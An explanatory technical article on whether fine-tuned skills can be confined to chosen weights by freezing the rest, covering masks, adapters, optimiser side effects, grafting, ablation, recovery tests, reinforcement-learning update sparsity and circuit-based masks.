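# Confining a fine-tuned skill to part of a neural network by freezing the rest

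## What it means to confine a skill to part of a network

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an already trained neural network to a new task, such as a new language or a different style of answering. It can usually change any of the numbers inside the network. Some developers instead keep most of those numbers fixed and train only a chosen part, or they add a small component and train only that. They hope this will confine the new skill to the trained part and keep it separate from what the network could already do.

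The most common reason to confine a skill is to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data damages what a network learned earlier. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), the damage can extend beyond scores on particular tasks to a model's reasoning, robustness and safety behaviour. Confinement might also let a developer who knew which numbers held a skill remove it without retraining the whole model. Anyone checking what the model learned from fine-tuning would have to examine millions of numbers instead of billions.

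### Weights, gradients and transformers

A neural network is a long calculation whose results depend on stored numbers called weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model, has about eight billion of them. In the forward pass the model converts text into lists of numbers, combines these with its weights layer after layer, and ends with a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and expresses the error as a single number, the loss $L$. The backward pass works through the same calculation in reverse and yields the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step then moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

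$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is a weight and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Fine-tuning repeats this procedure, starting from the finished weights of a base model and usually using far less data than the original training. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that nothing in the standard training objective penalises interference with earlier learning. For example, if the new data is all in Igbo, a language of Nigeria, the loss does not measure how well the model handles English.

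Most large language models are transformers. For each token a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention, one of the two main components of a layer, moves information between tokens, using four weight matrices that researchers write as $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. In Llama and similar models it computes

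$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}} \left( \sigma(W_{\text{gate}} h) \odot (W_{\text{up}} h) \right)$$

where $h$ is the incoming vector, $\sigma$ is a fixed curve applied to each entry, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of the vector inside the large brackets is a neuron, and its weights are one row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, one row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and one column of $W_{\text{down}}$. Earlier research locates much of a model's factual and linguistic knowledge in the feed-forward layers and treats attention mainly as routing. That is why Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, left attention untouched when they trained models further on twelve under-represented languages.

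### Freezing and adapters

Freezing means holding chosen weights at their base values while others train. The usual device is a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry $b$ per weight, which multiplies the update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, b \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Where $b$ is zero, the weight does not change. It is still used in every forward pass, and gradients still pass through it to trainable weights in earlier layers. The trainable part may be a few whole layers, certain columns of each matrix, or scattered neurons. To fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B for Welsh, Gurgurov and colleagues trained only the weights of 6,020 feed-forward neurons (74 million parameters, or 0.92% of the model). The mask may also vary with the training example, as in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024).

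Adapters leave the whole base model frozen and add new weights beside it. A bottleneck adapter takes the vector in the residual stream, shrinks it with one small matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, expands it with a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. In *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters*, Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) attached one to each of the 28 layers of a model with two billion weights. Each adapter shrank a vector of 2,048 numbers to 384, and together the adapters had 44 million weights. The more widely used LoRA adapter is a pair of small trained matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix.

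### Four claims about a confined skill

Someone who says that fine-tuning "put the skill in these weights" may mean any of the following:

1. Only the chosen weights changed.
2. The new skill depends on those weights.
3. The old abilities are unchanged while those weights are active.
4. Removing those weights removes the skill and nothing else.

Claim 1 is about stored numbers, and freezing guarantees it if implemented correctly. A careless implementation can still change frozen weights, for example because some optimisers shrink every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. This is easy to check by comparing the weight files from before and after training, as Tonmoy and colleagues do for every training run. The other claims are about behaviour, and in general only experiments can settle them.

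Languages make a good test case, because one can measure the new language and the old one separately. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, took OLMo 2, a chat model trained overwhelmingly on English, and produced separate versions for Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, each from 200 million tokens of plain text. Some versions had half of the columns in their weight matrices frozen. In one set the choice of columns was random. In another the researchers froze the half that mattered most to the model's existing abilities, scoring each weight by its size and the typical strength of its input on 500 samples of the original instruction data. They also tried AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size of its adapters during training. These are the scores of the version with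 seven billion weights, in per cent, averaged over the five languages:

| Training method | English instruction-following | English maths problems | Reading comprehension, new language | General knowledge, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.5 | 79.6 | 33.4 | 30.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.6 | 60.8 | 39.3 | 32.5 |
| Random half of columns frozen | 60.8 | 68.3 | 39.4 | 32.4 |
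| Highest-scoring half frozen | 66.9 | 75.2 | 40.3 | 33.3 |
| AdaLoRA | 66.9 | 72.1 | 31.8 | 29.9 |

With a random half of the columns frozen, the model learned the new languages about as well as under full fine-tuning, but its English maths score still fell by eleven points. A related method, which freezes about half of the weight matrices at random, gives an idea of how such losses appear in use. When the researchers asked the Igbo model trained with this method, in English, how to care for a wooden table, it began "To take care nke a wood table" and continued in a mix of English and Igbo. Across the five languages, 6.4% of replies to English prompts from models trained with this method mixed languages in this way, compared with 1.0% for the models with the highest-scoring half frozen.

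AdaLoRA preserved nearly all of the model's ability to follow instructions in English, but the model's reading comprehension in the new languages was slightly worse than before.

### Acquisition and retention

The two halves of that table are usually called acquisition, which is performance on the new task after fine-tuning, and retention, which is performance on the old ones. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, reports both for every method, because a method that keeps old abilities by failing to learn has not solved the problem. In experiments on teaching models new facts, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that freezing the feed-forward layers reduced forgetting because the model learned fewer facts. Across all the choices of frozen part in that study, learning more new facts went with more forgetting. The language results are a little more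 encouraging, since the two half-frozen models in the table learned about equally well but forgot by different amounts. So the choice of frozen weights can affect forgetting apart from how much the model learns, at least for this kind of skill.

Retention is the test of claim 3, and frozen weights can fail it because they still receive inputs from weights that have changed. One way to guarantee retention by construction is to skip the new weights on inputs that don't need them. Tonmoy and colleagues' adapters let a text-and-image model handle audio, and their code skips the adapters when the input contains no audio. On text, the model then performs exactly the base model's operations and returns bit-for-bit identical output. This guarantee covers only inputs on which the new weights never run. LoRA adapters normally run on every input, so the model's behaviour changes even though the base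 weights don't.

Both measures also depend on the choice of test. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained models on new languages with and without some English in the training data. Leaving English out made no difference to perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, but it harmed the models' ability to carry out tasks in the new language.

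### Ablation and transplants

Ablation means switching off part of a network, or resetting it to its base values, and seeing which abilities are lost. If the rest of the network was frozen during training, resetting the whole trainable part is a trivial test. Nothing else changed, so the reset restores the base model exactly and removes the new skill along with anything else the model learned in that training run.

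The whole difference between the two models therefore comes from the trained weights, but this doesn't show how much of the skill those weights contain and how much depends on the frozen ones. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) worked with models that often solved a problem and then answered in the wrong language. They trained only the last layers, 3–5% of the weights, and the share of answers in the requested language rose from below 20% to over 98%. The training more plausibly adjusted how the models select among languages they already had, so the result is not good evidence that their knowledge of Hindi or Arabic is stored in those layers.

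Ablation is more informative when it targets a smaller piece of a network, or a skill whose location nobody fixed in advance. The experimenter then has to decide what "off" means. Setting neurons to zero, the obvious choice, does not always work. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), it did not have the required effect on language neurons, and the researchers had to use −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. The experimenter also has to compare the damage with the effect on other skills. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed 1% of the weights in Qwen2.5-7B, choosing those important to all the languages they studied, and perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. English plainly depended on those weights, but so did the other languages, so the ablation did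 not cleanly remove English.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, use a better control, subtracting the harm done by switching off an equal number of random neurons. On that measure, removing the neurons most selective for Chinese from Mistral-7B raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 and on English text by only 0.013. But removing the neurons most selective for computer code cut accuracy on maths word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points in three models, although the problems are in ordinary English. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap between neighbouring languages. Zeroing weights specific to Russian in LLaMA-2-7B raised perplexity on Russian from 12.1 to 41.4 and on Ukrainian from 9.4 to 22.6, but on Italian only from 14.9 to 16.3. All these abilities came from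 the models' original training, so the figures do not measure how well freezing confines a new skill. They do suggest that claim 4 can fail through overlaps that few people would think to test.

Other evidence of where a skill is located is weaker than ablation. Armstrong and colleagues could tell which academic subject a question belonged to from a model's internal activity, with over 85% accuracy, yet found no group of neurons whose removal hurt performance on only one subject. The size of weight changes is also a poor guide. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared a maths-tuned model with its general-purpose counterpart and found that, of the 1% of channels (groups of weights) whose activity differed most, only 3.8–5.6% were also among the channels whose weights had changed most.

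A transplant runs the experiment in the opposite direction, copying selected trained weights into the base model to see whether the skill appears. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, call this grafting and write it as

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{tuned}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{base}}$$

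where $\gamma$ is a mask with a one for each weight to copy. In RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, they could recover over 95% of the fine-tuned performance by copying about 0.01% of the weights, even though training had been free to change the rest. *Weight Patching* (2026) applies the same idea to instruction-following in large models. If the experimenter copies the entire trainable part after training with frozen weights, the result is simply the fine-tuned model, so here as well the test becomes informative only for smaller pieces.

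A successful transplant shows that the copied piece is enough to produce the skill, given the rest of the base model, but not that the skill needs that piece. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) restored a lost skill in 19 of 32 experimental settings by transplanting internal values. It also switched off the entries of the residual stream from which a simple classifier could best read the skill, and accuracy stayed the same in all 32 settings. Claim 2 therefore requires ablation as well.

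### The recovery test

A model can also perform a task badly while keeping most of what it needs to do it well. Cloud and colleagues define robust unlearning as producing a model that lacks the internal mechanisms for a task, rather than one that merely performs it poorly. The recovery test checks for this difference by briefly fine-tuning the model after the removal and measuring how fast the skill returns. Any network will learn the skill eventually, so the speed must be compared with a reference point. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) treats a model retrained without the unwanted data as the ideal.

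*SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models unlearn, concludes that current techniques tend to suppress knowledge without erasing it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B from which hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge had supposedly been removed. After modest retraining, accuracy recovered by 27 percentage points for RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material, and by 30 points for a refinement of RMU.

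Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the test on language itself by zeroing the 1% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights most important to language in general. This raised perplexity on Chinese text from around 6 to over 250 million and destroyed the model's English too. They then trained the damaged model on Chinese. When the zeroed weights were allowed to change, 2,000 samples brought perplexity down to 6.05 on Chinese and 14.4 on English, close to the original 14.0. The rest of the network had evidently kept most of what both languages required. When the researchers instead froze the zeroed weights at zero, Chinese needed about 200,000 samples to recover, and English perplexity was still above 5,000 at the end.

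## Training a chosen part of the weights and testing whether the skill sits there

Masked fine-tuning is the most direct way to confine a skill. At each training step, the developer computes the gradient $g$, multiplies it by the mask $m$, and passes the result to the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes. If the optimiser is plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts $\eta \, (m \odot g)$ from the weights, a frozen weight keeps its base value exactly.

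### How a "frozen" weight can still move

Most developers of language models use a different optimiser, AdamW. Leaving aside a small correction for the first steps, the version in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* (PyTorch is a widely used software library for training neural networks) computes

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta \; - \; \eta \, \frac{\bar{g}}{\sqrt{\bar{v}} + \epsilon}$$

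Here $\bar{g}$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\bar{v}$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weight decay $\lambda$ pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step.

The mask affects only the second term, because the first contains no gradient. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies a supposedly frozen weight by 0.99999. After 10,000 steps the weight has shrunk by about 9.5%, to $0.99999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.905$ of its base value, although its gradient was zero throughout. PyTorch's default settings, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, have the same product and so the same effect.

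The second term can also move a frozen weight if that weight received gradients earlier in the run. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?* shows this in a single-weight network trained with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. After two ordinary updates the gradient is set to zero, but the next step still moves the weight from −2.61 to −3.19 because the running average still includes the earlier gradients. If the mask stays the same from the first step, the average for a frozen weight stays at zero. The problem arises when the mask changes during training, as it does in gradient routing.

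The safest remedy is to leave frozen weights out of the optimiser. According to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, an optimiser still performs its step when the gradient is zero, but skips it when there is no gradient. PyTorch stores one gradient per weight matrix, so this remedy works for whole frozen matrices or layers but not for a mask that selects scattered entries. With a mask like that, the developer has to apply the mask to the finished update or copy the base values back after each step.

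### Rules for choosing the trainable part

Some developers choose the trainable part by its position in the network, for example the last few layers or all the feed-forward matrices. The BitFit method trains only the biases, constants that some models add to the output of each matrix. Other developers score each weight, or each group of weights, by its relevance to the new task. The score may be how far the weight moved in an earlier fine-tuning run, how sensitive the loss is to it, or how active its neuron is on text from the task. Researchers can also interfere with a component and measure how much the output changes. As a control, they can train a part of the same size chosen at random. Developers who want to protect old abilities use similar scores to decide what to freeze.

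*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* found an overlap of about 4–6% between channels chosen by activity and channels chosen by weight change. That is more than the 1% expected by chance, so the two ways of scoring channels are related, but a developer who swapped one for the other would train an almost entirely different set of weights.

The same study compared the channels selected by activity for different abilities. English maths and Arabic maths shared about 25% of their channels, which the researchers take as a sign that abilities occupy separate places. But English maths shared 68% with English science, and Arabic maths shared 81% with Arabic science, so a mask chosen this way for Arabic maths is mostly a mask for Arabic. Resetting those channels to remove the maths would probably damage the science too, so the result counts against claim 4 (that removing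 the chosen weights removes the skill and nothing else). The resulting method also doesn't keep the skill confined, because after copying the selected channels from one model to another, it briefly fine-tunes every weight to make the parts work together.

When the score becomes available also matters. A rule based on position, or on activity in the base model, can produce a mask before any fine-tuning, but a rule based on how far weights move needs a model that has already learned the skill. The developer then has to train once to find the mask and again to use it. Much of the best evidence about where a skill sits comes from this second kind of mask.

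### Grafting a skill onto the base model

The term "skill localization" dates from a 2023 paper by Panigrahi and colleagues. Their grafting operation copies selected fine-tuned weights into the base model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base separately on 13 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or whether two sentences mean the same thing. To find the weights that mattered for each task, they held the base and fine-tuned values fixed and trained only a mask that selects which weights to copy.

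A list of zeros and ones has no gradient, so the researchers let each entry take values in between:

$$\gamma = \gamma_0 \odot (1 - \sigma(S)) + (1 - \gamma_0) \odot \sigma(S)$$

The starting mask $\gamma_0$ contained the 0.001% of weights that changed most in fine-tuning. $S$ is a list of trainable numbers, one per weight, and the function $\sigma$ maps each one to a value between 0 and 1. At first $\sigma(S)$ is close to zero everywhere, so the learned mask $\gamma$ is nearly the same as $\gamma_0$. Raising an entry of $S$ adds a weight that was outside the mask or drops one that was inside it. After a hundred training steps to lower the grafted model's loss, the masks contained fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model. At such small sizes, the learned masks did far better than masks made of the same number of most-changed weights, and better than random masks.

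The researchers then applied the learned mask to the base model and trained only the weights inside it, which is masked fine-tuning in the strict sense. The table gives the results for four tasks as percentages. These are accuracy scores, except for duplicate questions, where the F1 score balances missed duplicates against false alarms.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | Learned 0.01% copied into base model | Same 0.01% trained alone | All biases trained alone (0.1%) |
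|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| Topic of news items | 92.7 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 88.0 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| Duplicate questions | 79.6 | 76.3 | 78.1 | 79.4 |

Training only the biases works about as well as full fine-tuning. But when Panigrahi and colleagues fully fine-tuned the model and copied only its biases into the base model, the base model did not gain the skill. A developer can therefore train a skill into weights that would not have carried it after full fine-tuning, so finding where a skill is after full fine-tuning doesn't establish where it could be confined.

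The headline figure of over 95% is the grafted model's accuracy as a share of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, not the share of the improvement that grafting recovers. On the question-answering task in the table, guessing would score about 50%, so the graft recovers about 91% of the gap between guessing and full fine-tuning. For models trained on only 64 examples per class, three of the 13 tasks fell slightly short of 95%, at 93–94%. In GPT-2, an early model that generates text, the graft needed about 0.05% of the weights.

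The other 99.99% of the changes also affected the models' behavior. Fully fine-tuned models were badly overconfident, while grafted models, which leave those changes out, were much less so. On the question-answering task, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.2 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 1.0 with grafting. Grafted models also did at least five points better on some related tasks with different kinds of text. Panigrahi and colleagues infer that the small region holds the core of the skill, while many of the remaining changes fit quirks of the training data.

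A more serious limit is that these results came from models trained with SGD. When the researchers fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, no comparably small region carried the skill unless they penalised the total distance the weights moved. This may be because AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradients, so weights with tiny gradients move almost as far as weights with large ones. How localised a skill looks therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, and the 0.01% figure may not hold for the many models trained with AdamW.

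For several skills in one model, Panigrahi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on eight tasks at once and learned a separate mask for each. The masks hardly overlapped, though similar tasks shared a little more than unrelated ones. To see which tasks a mask helped, the researchers grafted one region at a time and measured the share of the improvement that it recovered:

$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{P_{\text{graft}} - P_{\text{base}}}{P_{\text{multi}} - P_{\text{base}}}$$

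Here $P$ is accuracy on a given task, for the grafted model, the base model and the eight-task model. Each region improved its own task and a few closely related ones. The benefit was not always mutual. For example, the region for one paraphrase task improved a second paraphrase task, but the second task's region did not improve the first. Grafting the regions for a group of tasks together recovered about 70% of the improvement on that group, but did not do the same for other tasks. In this setting, AdamW also produced separate regions without a penalty. The researchers speculate that having to do well on many tasks at once encourages a model to keep the skills separate.

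The researchers also tested whether the regions could reduce forgetting, training the model on the question-answering, news and sentiment tasks one after another. Ordinary fine-tuning cut accuracy on the first task from 88.0% to 67.5%. When training on each task could change only that task's region, excluding any weights that earlier tasks had used, accuracy on the first task ended at 86.5%. However, for each test the researchers rebuilt the model from the base weights plus the regions learned up to that task, so anyone using the method has to know which task the model is being used for.

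Grafting is limited evidence for claim 2 (that the skill depends on the chosen weights), because the fine-tuned model may hold a second copy of the skill in the weights outside the mask. The eight-task results are encouraging for claim 4 because the regions are selective. But adding one region to a base model is a different experiment from resetting one region in a model that has all eight skills and checking that the other seven still work.

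### Reinforcement learning changes few stored weights

Reinforcement learning leaves most weights at their base values even when none are frozen. In this kind of training, the model typically writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains a model to imitate given text. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning. Across seven training algorithms and ten models, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6–15% were unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, so freezing whole layers would not have reproduced the pattern.

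The researchers then tested whether the unchanged weights had needed to be trainable. They recorded which weights had changed, went back to the starting model, and repeated the training on the same data with the gradient masked so that only those weights could change. They did this for DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and for PRIME, which rewards individual steps of reasoning. With the mask, the average score rose from 40.3% to 41.9% for DPO and from 69.8% to 72.2% for PRIME. The masked and unmasked runs ended with the same values for 94.0% of all weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

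As a way to confine a skill, this is circular, because the mask comes from the run it is supposed to replace. A mask from a different run is only a rough substitute. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, 59% of the weights that a DPO run changed had also changed in a PRIME run (23% by chance), but only 33% of the weights that the PRIME run changed had also changed in the DPO run (13% by chance). Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that an algorithm that needs little compute, such as DPO, could supply part of the mask for one that needs more. In this example, the DPO mask would have frozen about two-thirds of the weights that PRIME changed.

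Training on text that a model already finds likely apparently changes few of its weights, so reinforcement learning as such does not seem to be the cause. In the researchers' experiments, supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model itself had generated left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged.

Part of the effect also comes from how computers store numbers. Developers usually run language models in BF16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A change to a weight $w$ smaller than roughly $|w|/256$ disappears in the rounding. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical step in reinforcement learning is around 0.000003, so the stored value may stay the same until about 26 steps in the same direction have accumulated. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured this in *Understanding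 and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* and found that at each step about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, but about 99% kept the same BF16 value.

Many training systems keep a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes add up until some of them show in the rounded version. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise states that rounding suppresses small updates made directly in BF16, whereas updates to a 32-bit copy can change every weight. The weight-decay example above assumes such a copy, because rounding would erase a shrinkage of one part in 100,000 per step applied directly to BF16 weights.

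Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) challenged the 2025 study in *The Path Not Taken*. The earlier study had counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by 0.00001 or less, regardless of the weight's size. They instead counted any change in the stored value. Reinforcement learning still left 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–19% for supervised fine-tuning. But when they raised the learning rate so that small updates were not lost to rounding, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They argue that the unchanged weights were receiving updates too small to alter their stored values.

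That matters more for claim 2 than for claim 1. A model that runs in BF16 uses only its stored BF16 values, so the weights that changed account for the whole difference in behaviour. The unchanged weights may still be relevant to the skill, since many of them would also have changed with finer storage or larger steps.

Zhu and colleagues nonetheless found a pattern in where the visible changes fall. They compared five models produced by different training runs from the same starting model, which had 1.5 billion weights. In a typical attention matrix, the weights that changed in both of two runs made up 58% of those that changed in either, compared with 43% expected by chance, and the changes formed stripes along the same rows and columns. Learning also depended on the choice of mask. Training only the "principal" weights, the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix, is a sensible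 rule for supervised fine-tuning, but it gave the worst results here. Training small weights outside that set closely followed the unmasked run. A rule that selects suitable weights for one kind of training can therefore work poorly for another.

The optimiser also affects how many weights change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with AdamW and again with SGD. With longer answers allowed, the average test scores were almost the same (69.5% with AdamW and 70.0% with SGD), but AdamW changed about 9% of the weights and SGD about 0.01%. If nearly all of AdamW's changes are unnecessary, a list of changed weights is a poor guide to where the skill sits. The result also fits with the failure to find small grafts in AdamW-trained models.

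These experiments show that training a small part of a network can be enough to teach it a skill by reinforcement learning. They don't support claim 4, because none of them resets a portion of the changed weights to see which abilities the network loses.

### A thin wrapper over an old ability

A skill can depend on a few weights that contain very little of it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using transformers small enough to analyze in detail. They trained the models on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often the letter *a* occurs, then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*, so a model could give the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. The researchers call such a small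 addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

After fine-tuning on this data, some models could no longer report the number of *a*'s. The researchers then searched for neurons whose removal would restore this ability. When the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough, and it also made the models less accurate at counting *b*'s. A simple classifier could still predict the number of *a*'s from the models' internal activity. The models were therefore still counting the *a*'s, and fine-tuning had changed how they used the count.

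They also tested recovery by training the models to count *a* again. Models that had practised counting *b* a lot before fine-tuning relearned the old task within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models with little of that practice took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a control that was first trained to count *b*. This last difference is modest, but the control reached full accuracy only with the larger of two learning rates, while the fine-tuned models reached it with either.

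A test on more natural text gave a similar result. Jain and colleagues took models that could write short children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. One method, which replaced the mention of a twist in the training instructions with something else, reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never seen twists in training. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps the share was 56% in the fine-tuned model and 31% in the control, and after 300 steps it was 69% and 44%. Results for individual models varied widely (one went from 88% to 50% between those two checks), so the existence of a gap is more certain than its exact size.

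The counting experiment includes an ablation, which grafting lacks. It supports claim 2, since the models' ability to count *b* depended on a handful of neurons. But those neurons relied on counting machinery already in the network before fine-tuning. The same could easily be true of a language model in which a developer trained 1% of the weights, and the developer could not tell from good test scores.

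The result is more awkward for claim 4. Removing the neurons took away the new behaviour and brought back the old one, which is about as clean a result as one could hope for in a toy model, but whatever the wrapper relied on remained. That may satisfy a developer who wants to undo a change in a model's behaviour, but it should not satisfy one who wants the model to lose an ability altogether, because further training could bring what remains back into use.

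It is unclear how far this carries over to large models. The wrappers were clearest when the fine-tuning data offered a shortcut and the learning rate was small. At a learning rate ten times higher, fine-tuning sometimes changed the underlying computation too. Low learning rates are common in practice, but a skill with little to build on in the base model, such as a language barely present in its training data, presumably needs more than a wrapper.

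### Maps that go out of date

If a skill draws on components the base model already has, the obvious plan is to find those components and train only those. Interpretability researchers call the components that carry out a task, and the connections between them, a circuit. To find a circuit, they replace the value one component passes to another with the value it passes on a different input, and keep the connections where this changes the output by more than some threshold.

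Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested the plan on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They first let every weight train and recomputed the circuit as they went. To measure how far it had moved, they added up the change in the importance of every connection:

$$\text{circuit distance} = \sum_{i \to j} \left| \, I_{\text{before}}(i \to j) - I_{\text{after}}(i \to j) \, \right|$$

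where $I(i \to j)$ is the effect on the output of interfering with the connection from component $i$ to component $j$. The circuits moved a good deal, even for a task on choosing the right gender that the model had already answered with over 85% accuracy. Connections involving attention moved much more than those involving the feed-forward part.

Chen and colleagues next compared three ways of training a model on arithmetic while trying to preserve its score on general science questions. One run trained every weight, another trained only the 800 components that formed the arithmetic circuit in the base model, and the third trained 800 random components with the same proportion of attention and feed-forward parts. Both restricted runs were more accurate than full fine-tuning, but training the circuit was not meaningfully better than training random components. The researchers' explanation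 is that circuits move during training, so restricting training to the original circuit froze some components that the skill would have come to use. Consistent with this, the circuit-based selection did beat a random one when both included more components.

The experiment provides limited evidence about learning a new skill, because accuracy on arithmetic never rose above its level before training. The comparison shows which mask did the least harm while the model was trained toward two goals. It also shows why controls matter. If the researchers had compared the circuit-based mask only with full fine-tuning, its success would have looked like proof that they had found where the model does arithmetic. For claim 2, this means that good performance after training only certain weights is not evidence that the skill was located there. Accuracy alone can't settle claim 4 either, because the researchers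 didn't remove anything.

Factual knowledge may be an exception, because the feed-forward circuits that support much of it move less. Chen and colleagues trained models to lose hazardous biology knowledge and scored them by how often they then got such questions wrong. The circuit-based mask scored 73.6%, the random one 71.6% and full fine-tuning 68.5%. Full fine-tuning kept the most accuracy on general questions, at 46.7%, followed by the circuit-based mask at 45.7% and the random one at 44.1%. When the target was the ability to continue a repeated pattern, which relies mainly on attention, the two masks were within one percentage point of each other on both measures. The researchers argue that earlier successes with circuit-based masks came largely from tasks that test factual knowledge. This is plausible, but a two-point advantage on one biology test is weak evidence for it.

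The researchers also fine-tuned a model with every weight free, found the arithmetic circuit in the result, and used that circuit as the mask for a new run from the base model. This updated mask clearly did better on both arithmetic and general questions. As with the masks from grafting and reinforcement learning, the developer has to train the whole model first to get it. Predicting where the circuit will end up would take less compute, and gradient-based scores looked the most promising for this in the researchers' comparison.

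## Why frozen weights do not by themselves keep old abilities

Consider a network with two layers and one weight in each:

$$\text{output} = b \cdot a \cdot x$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and an input of $x = 3$, the output $b \times a \times x$ is 6. Suppose a developer freezes $b$ and trains $a$ on a new task, which moves $a$ to 1.5. The old input now gives $2 \times 1.5 \times 3 = 9$. A comparison of the weight files would show that $b$ is unchanged, but its input has risen from 3 to 4.5, so its contribution to the old task has grown by half.

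If the developer had frozen $a$ and trained $b$ instead, the output would also have changed, but the product $a \cdot x$ would still be 3. Any other frozen weight that takes this product as input would work as before.

### Isolated and exposed cores

A frozen core is a set of neurons that a developer holds fixed to preserve what they compute. Aguilar calls a core isolated if no path leads into it from any trainable weight, and exposed if one does. Given the same external input, an isolated core computes the same values as it did before training. The inputs to an exposed core can change during training even though its weights don't, a change called drift.

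If a developer trains only the last few layers of a transformer, the frozen early layers form an isolated core. They process a given text exactly as they did before, because information flows from earlier layers to later ones. The model's answers can still change, since the trained layers sit between the core and the output. In a long reply, the changed words also become inputs to the frozen layers.

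Most other choices leave the core exposed, because of the residual stream. In a transformer with $L$ layers, the final vector for a token is a plain sum:

$$r^{(L)} = r^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( a^{(l)} + f^{(l)} \right)$$

Here $r^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector, and $a^{(l)}$ and $f^{(l)}$ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $l$ add to it. A frozen feed-forward neuron in layer 20 receives the sum of everything the first 19 layers have added to the stream, plus the output of attention in its own layer. Training any of those parts changes the neuron's input. The neuron has no separate connection to the trained parts that a developer could cut, because their output is already summed with everything else in the stream.

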